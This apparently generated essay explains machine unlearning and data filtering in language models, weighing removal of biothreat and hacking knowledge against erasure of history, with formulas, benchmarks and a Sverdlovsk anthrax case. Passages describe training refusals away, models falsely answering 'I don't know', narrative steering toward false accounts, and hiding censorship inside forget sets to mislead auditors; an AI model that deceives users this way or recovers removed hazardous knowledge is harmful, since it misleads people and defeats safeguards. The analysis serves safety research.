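# Telling the removal of hazardous knowledge apart from the erasure of history in AI models

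## What it means to remove knowledge from a language model

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It learns to do this from an enormous body of writing, and in the process it learns many facts, a few of them dangerous. Developers sometimes try to remove such knowledge or prevent the model from learning it. They usually do this for safety, but the techniques work the same way whatever the reason.

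Suppose two developers start from the same model. One removes its knowledge of how to make a pathogen spread more easily between people, and the other removes its knowledge of a massacre that an army carried out forty years ago. Both collect texts on their subject, run a procedure, and check that the model still does everything else about as well as before. A person who later asks about the missing subject gets nothing useful from either model and cannot easily tell whether the model never had the knowledge, lost it, or still contains it. The person also cannot see who decided on the removal or why.

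Developers commonly leave hazardous data out of training. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) recounts that the makers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group of organisms that includes humans), and that the makers of the protein model ESM3-open left out a large set of viral proteins. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI removed hacking-related data from the training material for its language model Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the model scored 81.0% on the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the measures. Some models also have politically driven gaps. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, rated an earlier Moonshot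 model as highly censored in Chinese and relatively uncensored in English.

### How a model comes to hold facts

A model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights. In training, a program feeds it a passage, compares its prediction for the next token with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the weights to make that token slightly more likely. After enough passages in which "Paris" follows "the capital of France is", the model completes the phrase correctly. Nobody enters the fact by hand, and no single weight contains it.

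*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) compared saved copies of the open model OLMo from different stages of training and found that a fact's frequency in the training text strongly predicts whether the model recalls it. Models also lose facts during training, and *LMEnt* (2025) found that frequency alone does not determine which ones. Still, an event that appears in a few hundred documents is presumably much easier to keep out of a model than one that appears in millions.

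A model can also store only a limited amount of information. Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated that GPT-family models can memorise about 3.6 bits per parameter. For a model with seven billion parameters, that is roughly three gigabytes, far less than the text it trains on. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a public database of facts, would take about a trillion parameters. If a small model cannot name the commander responsible for a massacre, that by itself is weak evidence that somebody removed the name, because the model may never have had room for it.

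Knowledge is hard to delete from a language model because it is stored diffusely. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) stress in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that a model is not a database, so nobody can find the entry for a fact and delete it. Facts are also scattered across the training text. Liu (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, gives the example of "Biden is the US president", which appeared in news articles, books, casual messages and Liu's own blog post.

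### Where developers can withhold knowledge

Before training a model, developers can leave chosen texts out of the training data so that the model never learns from them. This is called pretraining data filtering. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) used it for knowledge related to biological threats. They flagged documents using a list of suspicious terms, then used a small classifier trained on expert-labelled examples to select which of the flagged documents to drop. The resulting models scored close to chance on questions about the subject.

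A filtered model keeps whatever knowledge the filter missed, and it can work out more from neighbouring subjects. Even small amounts of missed text can matter. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2, an early model trained on English documents, learned basic French from the occasional French phrase in them. A filtered model can also use knowledge that somebody supplies in the prompt, which is why O'Brien (2026) has since argued that filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and train further. This affects the two developers differently, because an attacker with a technical paper can give it to the filtered model and ask for help, while a student who has never heard of the massacre has no such material to supply.

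Developers can combine filtering with training against a subject. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) alternated normal training on filtered text with steps that pushed the model away from medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. An attacker needed more than twenty times as much medical text to bring a one-billion-parameter model trained this way up to the level of an unfiltered model as to do the same for a model trained with filtering alone.

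Once a model exists, developers can change its weights instead. Unlearning, in the broad sense now common in the field, means changing a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, chosen knowledge. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, sorts the methods by aim. Likelihood suppression makes selected answers less probable, often by running the usual training step in reverse. Representation obfuscation distorts the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a text, so that its output on the subject becomes vague or confused.

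Either approach can leave much of the knowledge in the model. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, review findings that many methods intended to remove knowledge act in practice like suppression, meaning that the model stops stating knowledge it still holds. Rathi and Radford read the literature as showing that current methods fail after a few steps of further training (fine-tuning) by someone who wants to recover the knowledge.

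Overwriting replaces one fact with another, and Yoon and colleagues class it as knowledge editing. In an experiment that Liu describes, researchers tried to make a model forget Harry Potter by training it on plausible alternatives written by GPT-4, such as a Potter who studies baking. The model may still retain the old association. In *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) accept an edit as evidence of removal only to the extent that someone has tested for the old fact's remaining influence. Unlike silence, overwriting can also mislead the user. A wrong recipe for a pathogen mostly just fails, but a wrong account of a massacre is a falsehood about real people, written as fluently as the truth. One can call this narrative steering, which means answering with a slanted or false account where a refusal might have alerted the reader.

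Training a model to refuse leaves the knowledge in the weights, as O'Brien notes, and people with access to the weights can train the refusal away. The wording of the refusal also matters, because a user who reads "I can't help with that" knows that something is off limits. Some methods instead train the model to answer "I don't know", which is untrue if the weights still hold the answer, and which looks exactly like the reply of a small model that really doesn't know.

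The last opportunity is outside the weights, where developers can screen the user's questions, screen the model's answers, or add hidden instructions to every conversation. The model keeps all of its knowledge. The complete system may even need extra knowledge of the forbidden subject, because a filter has to recognise what it blocks, as Bogen and colleagues point out using the example of Spiderman. A filter that catches questions about a massacre must contain, in some form, a description of that massacre, which an investigator with access to the system might find. Developers have little control over these measures in open-weight models, because people who run the files on their own machines can leave the filters out.

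### The forget set, the retain set and the retrained reference

Computer scientists had defined removal exactly before they applied the idea to language models. The definition arose from European privacy law, which gives people a right to have their personal data erased. That right raised the question of what erasure means for a model already trained on that data.

The forget set $F$ is the part of the full training set $D$ whose influence should disappear. The retain set, $R = D \setminus F$, is everything else, and the model's behavior on it should not change. (In practice, both terms also refer to sets of questions.) The retrained reference is a model trained from scratch on $R$ alone. Unlearning succeeds if the altered model matches the retrained reference.

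Training involves chance, for instance in the starting weights, so two runs on the same data produce two different models. The comparison therefore has to be between probability distributions over models. In the definitions that Yoon and colleagues set out, exact unlearning requires the two distributions to be equal, and approximate unlearning allows a distance of at most $\tau$ between them, on some stated measure. A popular version comes from differential privacy, a mathematical framework for limiting what a computation reveals about any one record. Write $\Theta'$ for the altered model and $\Theta_R$ for the retrained reference. For every set $S$ of possible outcomes it must be true that

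$$\Pr[\Theta' \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\Theta_R \in S] + \delta,$$

and also that the inequality holds with $\Theta'$ and $\Theta_R$ exchanged. If $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero, no test on the models can distinguish unlearning from retraining. Larger values permit larger differences.

A model can match the retrained reference and still answer questions about events covered in the forget set. Suppose the forget set is one newspaper's archive, which includes reports of a massacre that other newspapers in the training data also covered. The reference, retrained without the archive, will still describe the massacre, and so should a correctly altered model. A model that refuses every question about the massacre doesn't match the reference, even though it would get a perfect score on a test that only counts unanswered questions.

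Retraining a large model to serve as the reference is often too expensive, so Yoon and colleagues accept a declared substitute, such as a smaller retrained model or a copy saved before the forget set entered training. It is also hard to predict how the reference would respond. Liu asks how a model trained without the relevant texts should describe Biden, if not as a politician, and has no definite answer.

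*On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) shows that the result of unlearning can depend on the order in which a model was trained on its data. The researchers trained copies of the same models on the same four datasets in four different orders, then applied the same unlearning procedure to one of the datasets. The loss of accuracy on a mathematics test differed by more than 20% depending on the order. They also proved that, for a simplified linear model, the gap between two such copies grows exponentially with the number of unlearning steps. A procedure that uses only the forget set and ignores the order of training therefore cannot bring every copy to the same reference. The result does not cover methods that also use the retain set or that prepare for deletion during the original training.

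### Deletion by dataset and behaviour by policy

Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for deletion in this exact sense, where a dataset defines the target. In their view, likelihood suppression, obfuscation, editing, refusal and filters instead try to make the model behave in a way defined by a policy. A list of training documents can't settle what such a policy should cover. If the model must forget bomb-making, somebody has to decide whether that covers only step-by-step instructions or also a large part of chemistry. If it must forget that Paris is the capital of France, somebody has to decide whether it may still place the Eiffel Tower in the capital.

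Removal for safety nearly always works by policy. The standard test, WMDP, consists of multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity, and a method does well if the model's accuracy on them drops. Nobody specifies which documents taught the model the answers. Yoon and colleagues observe that the test measures whether a capability has shrunk. It includes no comparison with a model retrained without those documents.

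An official who wants to erase a massacre from a model must likewise decide whether the policy covers only the shootings or also the curfew, the names of the dead, the minister who resigned and the vigil that exiles hold every year. Even faithfully deleting any one archive would not satisfy the official, because the model could still describe the massacre from other sources.

There are exceptions on both sides. A laboratory might want to delete one leaked protocol, and a court might order the deletion of one publisher's archive. Filtering belongs partly to each category. A filtered model is the retrained reference for the documents the developer drops, since it never trained on them. But somebody chose those documents according to an idea of the subject, usually with a classifier, and that idea is a policy. Outsiders rarely see that policy. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* web page notes that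 some model providers report filtering for safety and that none describe their methods.

Not everyone accepts the strict vocabulary. Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025), in *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, count any technique that modifies the parameters as unlearning and exclude only filters and similar methods. Xu and colleagues point out that an unlearning request for a language model need not identify any subset of the training data, because a fact may come from records that nobody can list. This seems right and is a good reason to keep the wider usage. It doesn't weaken the main complaint of Yoon and colleagues, that a drop in correct answers shows that behaviour has changed but is not enough to support a claim of deletion.

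### Three questions about any removal

If a policy sets the target in both cases, a technical summary such as "accuracy fell on the forget set and held steady on the retain set" describes the removal of knowledge about the pathogen and about the massacre equally well. Three questions distinguish the two cases: whether the knowledge is gone or only hidden, which subject the removal affected, and whether the removal was justified.

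The thoroughness of a removal, the subjects it affects and its justification can vary independently. A developer may hide a dangerous protocol badly or thoroughly delete a model's knowledge of a massacre. Removal may also affect subjects the developer did not name, since Bogen and colleagues warn that taking out a chosen set of facts can change a model's answers on seemingly unrelated ones. Experiments on the model can address thoroughness and the subjects affected, but justification depends on facts outside the model, starting with who wanted the removal. Xu and colleagues distinguish the party that requests a removal, the party that authorises it and the operator that carries it out, though one party may hold several of these roles. When a single office holds all three, nobody independent has examined the reason for the removal.

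Hazardous knowledge is knowledge that would materially help someone cause mass harm. The usual example is information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) filtered out of training data at the AI company Anthropic in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. The fact that anthrax kills people doesn't qualify, because it doesn't materially help anyone make anthrax. Historical erasure is removing or hiding knowledge of real events because it is inconvenient to those in power.

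Historical erasure is defined partly by the reason for removing the knowledge, so a state's involvement is not enough to establish it. China's draft export controls of October 2026 would ban the export of AI technology for generating malware, and AsiaOne reports that the draft cites attacks on critical infrastructure. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to mitigate systemic risks, and Marino and colleagues list unlearning among the possible means. Europe's right to erasure protects private individuals, with exceptions where keeping the data serves the public interest or certain research. None of these measures is an attempt to hide the past. A private company can also erase history without a government order, for example to stay in a market.

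Some documents fall under both definitions. The trial record of a state's poison-gas programme, for example, might name the victims and describe how the gas was synthesised. A developer can remove the hazard by cutting the synthesis and keeping the names. Dropping the whole record also removes the account of the crime, and only a written explanation of the developer's reasons can show whether that was an accident.

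## Why unlearning methods work the same on weapons knowledge and on history

Training lowers a number called the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its training text. Most unlearning does the same with a different loss. In slightly changed symbols, the general form that Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, give for it is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta; F) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta; R).$$

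Here $\theta$ stands for all the model's weights, $F$ for the forget set and $R$ for the retain set. The forget loss falls as the model gets worse on $F$, and the retain loss rises as the model gets worse on $R$ or drifts from its earlier behaviour there. The developer picks $\alpha$ to set how heavily damage to $R$ counts. To switch from removing knowledge of pathogens to removing knowledge of a massacre, a developer loads different files as $F$ and $R$ and runs the same program.

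Gradient ascent, negative preference optimization (NPO) and representation misdirection (RMU) are well-known ways of filling in the forget loss.

### Gradient ascent

Gradient ascent runs the usual training step in reverse on the forget set, so that its text becomes less probable. Let $x$ be a prompt, $y$ the response that goes with it in the forget set, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives that response. The developer minimises

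$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim F}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim F}$ means the average over all pairs in $F$. If the model gives the right year for some event with probability 0.9, the logarithm is about −0.1. By the time the probability has fallen to 0.01, the logarithm is −4.6. (Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, print the loss with the opposite sign, in which case the developer has to maximise it.)

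Gradient ascent lowers the logarithm of an answer's probability, which has no lower limit, so the procedure never finishes. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) showed in *Negative Preference Optimization* that it keeps lowering that probability just as forcefully after the model has stopped giving the answer. If the run goes on too long, the model produces gibberish on every subject, which they call catastrophic collapse.

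*Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) introduced unlearning to language models as a way to make them forget private information, a purpose unrelated to weapons or history.

### Negative preference optimization

Zhang and colleagues designed NPO to avoid the collapse. They started from preference optimization, a common way of teaching a model which answers people like. In that method people compare two answers to the same prompt, and training makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. NPO drops the better answer and treats every response in the forget set as a worse one:

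$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim F}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before the unlearning, and $\beta$ is a positive constant that the developer chooses. The fraction starts at 1 and shrinks towards 0 as the response becomes less likely, so the loss can't go below zero.

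The steps also get smaller. Each forget-set pair pushes on the weights exactly as in gradient ascent, but multiplied by

$$W = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{\beta} + \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\beta}}.$$

$W$ starts at 1. With $\beta = 1$, it falls to about 0.18 when the response is a tenth as likely as it was at the start, and to about 0.02 when it is a hundredth as likely. If the developer sets $\beta$ close to zero, $W$ stays near 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent. For a simplified classifier, Zhang and colleagues proved that gradient ascent moves the weights away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while NPO moves them only in proportion to the logarithm of that number.

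NPO treats a response as unwanted simply because it is in the forget set. Unlike ordinary preference optimization, it doesn't require anyone to have judged the response to be bad, despite the word "preference" in its name.

*Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) points out that the developer also doesn't have to supply an alternative response. But the probabilities of all possible responses add up to one, so any probability the unwanted response loses must go to others, and the forget loss does not determine which. When Zhang and colleagues tried NPO with a retain loss on questions about invented authors, the model answered the forget-set questions with fluent but false sentences of the usual form.

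### Representation misdirection

RMU was built for weapons knowledge. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced it together with the multiple-choice test that is now standard for hazardous knowledge. It works on the activations inside the model and leaves the output probabilities to follow:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim F}\Big[\tfrac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t\in x}\lVert h_\theta(t) - c\,u\rVert^2\Big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim R}\Big[\tfrac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t\in x}\lVert h_\theta(t) - h_{\text{ref}}(t)\rVert^2\Big].$$

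In this formula, $x$ is a passage of $|x|$ tokens, and $h_\theta(t)$ is the list of activations at one chosen layer when the model reads token $t$. $h_{\text{ref}}(t)$ is the same list from the original model. The program draws $u$, a list of random numbers scaled to length 1, once at the start and keeps it fixed. The developer chooses $c$, which scales $u$. The double bars denote the distance between two lists of numbers.

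The left half of the formula moves the activations on forget-set text towards a large random vector, and the right half keeps the activations on retain-set text where they were. Li and colleagues' experiments suggest that later layers process the enlarged activations poorly. The intervention is quite local. For Zephyr-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, they calculated the loss at layer 7 and changed only layers 5 to 7.

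An earlier version of the method steered the model's activations in a direction meant to resemble a novice's in the subject. Further experiments showed that the effect depended on the size of the activations and that their direction didn't matter, so Li and colleagues replaced the novice direction with a random one. The novice direction was the closest any of these losses came to including an idea about the subject, and the method worked just as well without it.

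### The reason is not an input

The symbols in the three formulas stand for models, texts, constants and random numbers, and none represents danger, truth or motive. Gradient ascent would lower the probability of the sentences in the forget set in the same way if they were all false. A developer's opinion about what is dangerous affects the calculation only through the files and settings the developer chooses.

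Li and colleagues applied RMU to biology and hacking. They could have applied the same formula to chemistry, but they explained that they chose not to because they weren't sure the gain in safety would outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities.

Researchers have used the same methods on harmless subjects. Li and colleagues ran RMU with law textbooks as the forget set, and the model's accuracy on law questions fell from 56.7% to 27.8%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, applied RMU and a form of gradient ascent to a version of the WMDP questions and to the dates of major twentieth-century events. Accuracy dropped in both cases, but most of the information was still hidden in the weights.

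The tests have the same limitation as the methods. Write $M_0$ for the model before the removal and $M_1$ for the model after it. A test that compares accuracy on the two sets before and after is a function

$$T(M_0, M_1, F, R).$$

Suppose a biosecurity team and a censor start from the same model and choose the same forget set, retain set, settings and random numbers. They end up with identical models, so $T$ returns the same result for both. If $T$ were meant to identify the reason for the removal, it would be wrong about one of them. Comparing $M_1$ with a retrained reference doesn't help, because a developer builds the reference from the training data and the forget set, without using the reason for the removal.

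The conclusion assumes that the test uses only the models and the sets, which is true by construction. It also assumes that people with different reasons could plausibly choose the same sets. This second assumption is the crucial one, because if safety teams and censors always chose visibly different texts, an auditor could infer the reason from the texts even though no symbol stands for it.

(The survey by Ren and colleagues classifies unlearning methods by their "intention", which could cause confusion here. They mean whether a method aims to remove knowledge or only to suppress it. A censor and a biosecurity team could both want real removal.)

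### An auditor can read the forget set

The best objection to this argument is that an auditor can read the forget set instead of relying on the formula. If the set contains the names of the dead, the testimony of their families and the findings of a commission of inquiry, the auditor is unlikely to conclude that the developer was trying to prevent terrorism.

This is a good objection, and it is correct about the subject. It is also partly correct about the reason. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, gives the odds after reading the set:

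$$\frac{P(\text{erasure}\mid F)}{P(\text{safety}\mid F)} = \frac{P(F\mid \text{erasure})}{P(F\mid \text{safety})}\times\frac{P(\text{erasure})}{P(\text{safety})}.$$

Suppose the auditor initially thinks historical erasure and safety are equally likely, and judges that a censor would be fifty times as likely as a safety team to assemble such a set. The odds are then fifty to one in favor of erasure. But the auditor bases the number fifty on knowledge of politics and biosecurity, not on any measurement of the model.

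A forget set's subject matter can also mislead an auditor about its purpose. Deeb and Roger used 785 questions about historical dates because they needed facts that a model could not work out from one another, and dates were convenient. An auditor who found the set without that explanation would see an attempt to delete twentieth-century history from Llama 3. A forget set full of names or news reports can likewise come from a privacy request or a court order.

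A censor who expects an audit can exploit the ambiguity by hiding fifty articles about a state crime among ten thousand microbiology papers. An auditor could easily miss the articles, and the censor could truthfully describe the set as a whole as microbiology. The auditor also depends on the developer to hand over the set it actually used.

The rule for choosing the texts is often better evidence than their subject. For their forget set on hacking, Li and colleagues searched the code-sharing site GitHub for chosen terms, had a language model score each passage from 0 to 10 for detailed offensive procedure, and kept only passages that scored 9 or more. Their instructions to the scoring model excluded textbooks and general information without usable steps, so a history of a famous cyberattack should have been left out of the forget set. The biology forget set consists of papers from the medical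 database PubMed that were used in writing the test questions. It contains whole papers, including any history in them.

A narrow rule makes a safety motive more believable, but a developer can still apply a respectable rule for a bad reason. Only evidence about the people involved can show what their motive was.

### Where the two uses might differ in practice

A model may store weapons knowledge and knowledge of events differently, in which case the same unlearning formula could work better on one than on the other.

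The best measurements concern how a fact's frequency in the training data affects how hard it is to remove. Krishnan and colleagues invented 10,000 biographies and trained small models on them from scratch, showing some biographies ten times as often as others. They then used gradient ascent to make the models forget particular details, such as where a person worked. For the smallest model, scores on questions about the employer fell below 20% in both groups. But when the model had to continue a biography from its opening, it still scored about 20 points higher on the frequent group than on the rare group. The models retained more of the frequent facts than their answers suggested, and frequent facts were harder to remove at every model size tested.

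Rare facts were also easier to remove than common ones when the facts were real. The researchers tested this on OLMo-7B, whose training data they could search, by trying to remove capital cities, book authors, and assorted facts from Wikipedia. In each collection, the common facts were at least a hundred times as frequent as the rare ones.

This suggests that a censor would have more trouble removing a world-famous massacre than one that only a few local newspapers covered, which is unfortunate because the obscure event has fewer other records. But rarity doesn't distinguish history from hazardous knowledge, since a specialised laboratory protocol is also rare. None of the facts in these experiments was hazardous, so we can only guess whether the two kinds of knowledge behave alike when they appear equally often.

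Practical skill may make a bigger difference. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a dangerous capability emerges from many pieces of knowledge, most of them harmless on their own. A model that has lost a particular chemical synthesis might reconstruct it, or find another route, from the chemistry it still has. Deeb and Roger faced a version of this problem when they prepared their data. They had to filter the WMDP questions because some tested skill and others relied on the same information, so a model could recover an answer without having stored it separately.

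A model can't deduce the names of a massacre's victims from general knowledge of armies, cities and ballistics. If a developer really removes those names from the weights, only a document can bring them back. Barez and colleagues consider privacy the most workable use of unlearning because it concerns specific, identifiable data. The names and dates of a massacre are much more like private data than like a capability. Unlearning may therefore be better suited to erasing history than to preventing weapons development, though this is conjecture. Deeb and Roger's results count somewhat against it for current methods, which mostly failed to remove dates too.

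Less is known about entanglement, the extent to which removing one fact disturbs others. Cooper and colleagues, in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, criticise proponents of unlearning for assuming that a developer can cleanly target a topic such as synthetic biology. Barez and colleagues add that a model without detailed knowledge of security flaws may fail to recognise and avoid them. Some measurements support the general worry. When Li and colleagues removed a model's knowledge of law, it also lost much of its knowledge of jurisprudence, although they had picked law partly because it seemed fairly separate from other subjects. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* likewise found that success depends heavily on the kind of text a developer wants the model to forget.

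For history, one can only extrapolate. Removing knowledge of a massacre might damage the model's account of the minister who resigned over it, or of the city where it happened. Such damage could help an investigator notice the removal, but it could also make the erasure more complete than the censor planned.

### A leak that is both hazard and history

An anthrax outbreak that began in April 1979 killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city now called Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials said the victims had eaten meat from infected animals, and the KGB confiscated the hospital records. But two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, kept notes and tissue samples from the autopsies, which later showed that the victims had inhaled the bacteria.

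People do catch anthrax from livestock, and Matthew Meselson, an American biologist who studied the case for years, at first found the meat account plausible. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military was responsible. Meselson and colleagues (1994) published their own investigation, *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, in the journal *Science*. They used interviews with survivors and relatives, gravestones and an official list of the dead to work out where the victims had been in early April.

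Most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip that ran from a military microbiology facility to the southern edge of the city. Farther south, livestock had died along the same line. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction shortly before people fell ill. Contaminated meat could not easily explain this pattern, and Meselson and colleagues concluded that the facility had released anthrax into the air.

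A cautious biosecurity team might put the *Science* article in a forget set because it analyses how a pathogen spread through a city. A government that wants to defend the meat story might include the same article because it refutes that story. If both include every document that mentions the outbreak, their forget sets will be identical even though their motives differ.

The cautious team is plausible. Li and colleagues included the history of biological weapons and bioterrorism in WMDP, covering the methods, strains and delivery systems of past attacks, because someone planning an attack might learn from them. They used only public information, and their aim was plainly safety. But a developer who collects PubMed papers on this history could easily pick up the *Science* article, which PubMed lists.

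NPO could do worse than leave a gap, because the model might start repeating the Soviet cover story that tainted meat caused the outbreak, although nobody trained it to. Suppose the forget set pairs a question about the cause with the answer that spores escaped from a military facility. As that answer becomes less likely, others must become more likely, and tainted meat is probably the most common alternative in the training text. No one seems to have tried this, so it is speculation, but the experiment with invented authors makes it believable. A model altered with RMU might instead produce gibberish, as one did when Li and colleagues tried to force a hazardous answer out of it, but that would at least alert the reader.

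A safety removal doesn't have to take the whole subject. Most questions about Sverdlovsk are easy to sort:

| Question | Effect of a well-aimed safety removal | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| What happened in Sverdlovsk in April 1979? | None | The answer describes an event and helps nobody make a weapon |
| What cause did Soviet officials give, and who took the hospital records? | None | The answer concerns the conduct of a government |
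| How did investigators rule out tainted meat? | None | Interviews, gravestones and wind records are evidence about the past |
| How do doctors recognise and treat inhaled anthrax? | None | The knowledge protects people |
| How could someone prepare anthrax for use as a weapon? | The model should lose the answer | The knowledge would materially help an attacker |
| How could someone obtain a dangerous strain without the supplier noticing? | The model should lose the answer | The knowledge would materially help an attacker |
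| How much material escaped, and how did it spread? | Open to dispute | The answer supports the historical finding and also bears on a weapon's effects |

The disputed question, whether a model should be able to reason in detail about the size of the 1979 Sverdlovsk anthrax release, is the only one that needs an expert. Meselson and colleagues estimated that size as part of their case, and a specialist might reasonably want a model not to work through such figures. A developer could remove the calculation and still keep the map of the victims' locations, the wind direction and the victims' names. Concern about weapons doesn't require a model to also forget that hospital records were confiscated or that officials blamed tainted meat.

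## Experiments on removing hazardous knowledge: how much goes, and what goes with it

A precise safety removal would leave a model able to explain how investigators ruled out tainted meat as the cause of the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak. Researchers mostly measure the precision of real removals with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. A benchmark can only reveal losses that its questions cover. Most of the work uses four benchmarks from 2024: WMDP, TOFU, MUSE and RWKU.

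### What the four benchmarks measure

WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, cost more than $200,000 to write. To avoid publishing dangerous questions, Li and colleagues had experts write about precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous knowledge, and held back 122 biology questions as too sensitive. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning, so the public questions seem to be a reasonable proxy for the sensitive ones. A model with a low score probably lacks facts that an attacker would need, but a high score doesn't make a model dangerous, because using the facts takes further skill.

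Some WMDP questions are about history, including one reprinted in *Deep Ignorance* about why microbiologists and historians find it hard to tell natural epidemics from deliberate attacks. The correct answer is that reliable data are scarce and alleged attacks are secret. Meselson had nearly the same problem in Sverdlovsk. But WMDP counts all its questions as hazardous, so a developer's result improves when the model gets this one wrong.

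TOFU tests forgetting with invented facts instead of real knowledge. Researchers teach a model facts about fictional authors and then try to make it forget some of what it learned. Since they know which texts taught the model each fact, they can train another copy without those texts and use it as the retrained reference. According to *SHRED* (2026), the score for remaining ability is the harmonic mean of results on questions about other invented authors, real authors and the world in general, so it falls sharply if any of the three collapses. The drawback is that a model may store a few recently learned facts about a nonexistent novelist very differently from an event that appears in thousands of documents.

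MUSE tests the removal of a body of text, such as a set of books, mainly to address copyright concerns. *SHRED* explains that one of MUSE's scores compares the altered model with a retrained reference model. Zero means the two match, and a negative score means the altered model still shows signs of having trained on the deleted text. A positive score means the deleted text looks even less familiar to the model than text it has never seen. Auditors should notice a positive score, because simply never having trained on the text wouldn't produce one.

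RWKU is the benchmark that comes closest to testing the removal of historical knowledge. It targets 200 famous people whom models know from their original training, and it supplies neither a forget set nor a retain set. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2026) counts 13,131 questions about the targets. More than half are designed to elicit the knowledge indirectly, for example through role play or, as *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) notes, by switching languages. Another 11,379 questions cover neighbouring facts that the model should keep.

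*Confess What You Know* (2026) lists questions written for an experiment whose target was Donald Trump, one of the 200 people. Some are about his birthday and university, but others are about which agreement replaced NAFTA and which Middle East agreements his administration brokered in 2020. A model that fails them all has lost knowledge of several countries' history as well as Trump's biography.

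RWKU's scoring is also a poor fit for history. A program compares the model's answer with the correct one using a measure called ROUGE-L recall:

$$R = \frac{\text{LCS}(\text{answer}, \text{reference})}{|\text{reference}|}.$$

The score is the largest number of words from the correct answer that also appear in the model's answer in the same order, divided by the number of words in the correct answer. A refusal and a false story can both score zero, so the measure doesn't distinguish silence from narrative steering. A denial can also score as knowledge. Suppose the correct answer to a question about Sverdlovsk is "a military facility". The reply "tainted meat, never a military facility" contains all three words in order, so it scores 1, the same as the correct answer.

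Current results on RWKU are mixed. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) describes an attempt to remove 20 of the people, in five rounds of four, from a Llama model with three billion parameters. One existing method for repeated removals made the model forget them but destroyed most of its general ability. Another damaged general ability and still left much of the knowledge in place. The paper's technique, which restricts the direction of each change to the weights, kept general ability stable. However, the test covered only 20 people, and a censor might want to remove much more.

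### Leaving biothreat knowledge out of training

*Deep Ignorance* tested filtering the training data, whereas most unlearning experiments start from a finished model. It trained a set of 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text, and varied the filter.

To build the filter, the researchers had a language model extract 6,178 technical terms, including "coronaviruses" and "inactivated vaccine", from 15,231 papers in WMDP's biology forget set. Any document containing two or more of these terms counted as suspect, as did about 8.4% of documents in the main training phase. The strong filter dropped every suspect document. The weak filter did the same for the first 500 billion tokens. For the final 50 billion, which included more science, it passed suspect documents to a small classifier and dropped only those the classifier also flagged, about 5% of the total.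 Using both the term list and the classifier throughout would have added less than 1% to the compute used for training.

Always picking the longest answer gets 46% of WMDP's 1,273 biology questions right, and three language models could answer 405 of them from the options alone, so the researchers first discarded those 405. They also ran a version that doesn't show the model the options. Instead, a program checks which of the four answers the model rates as most probable. For general knowledge, they used MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, and three tests of reading and common sense.

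| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biothreat questions, options visible | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Biothreat questions, no options | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of the four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

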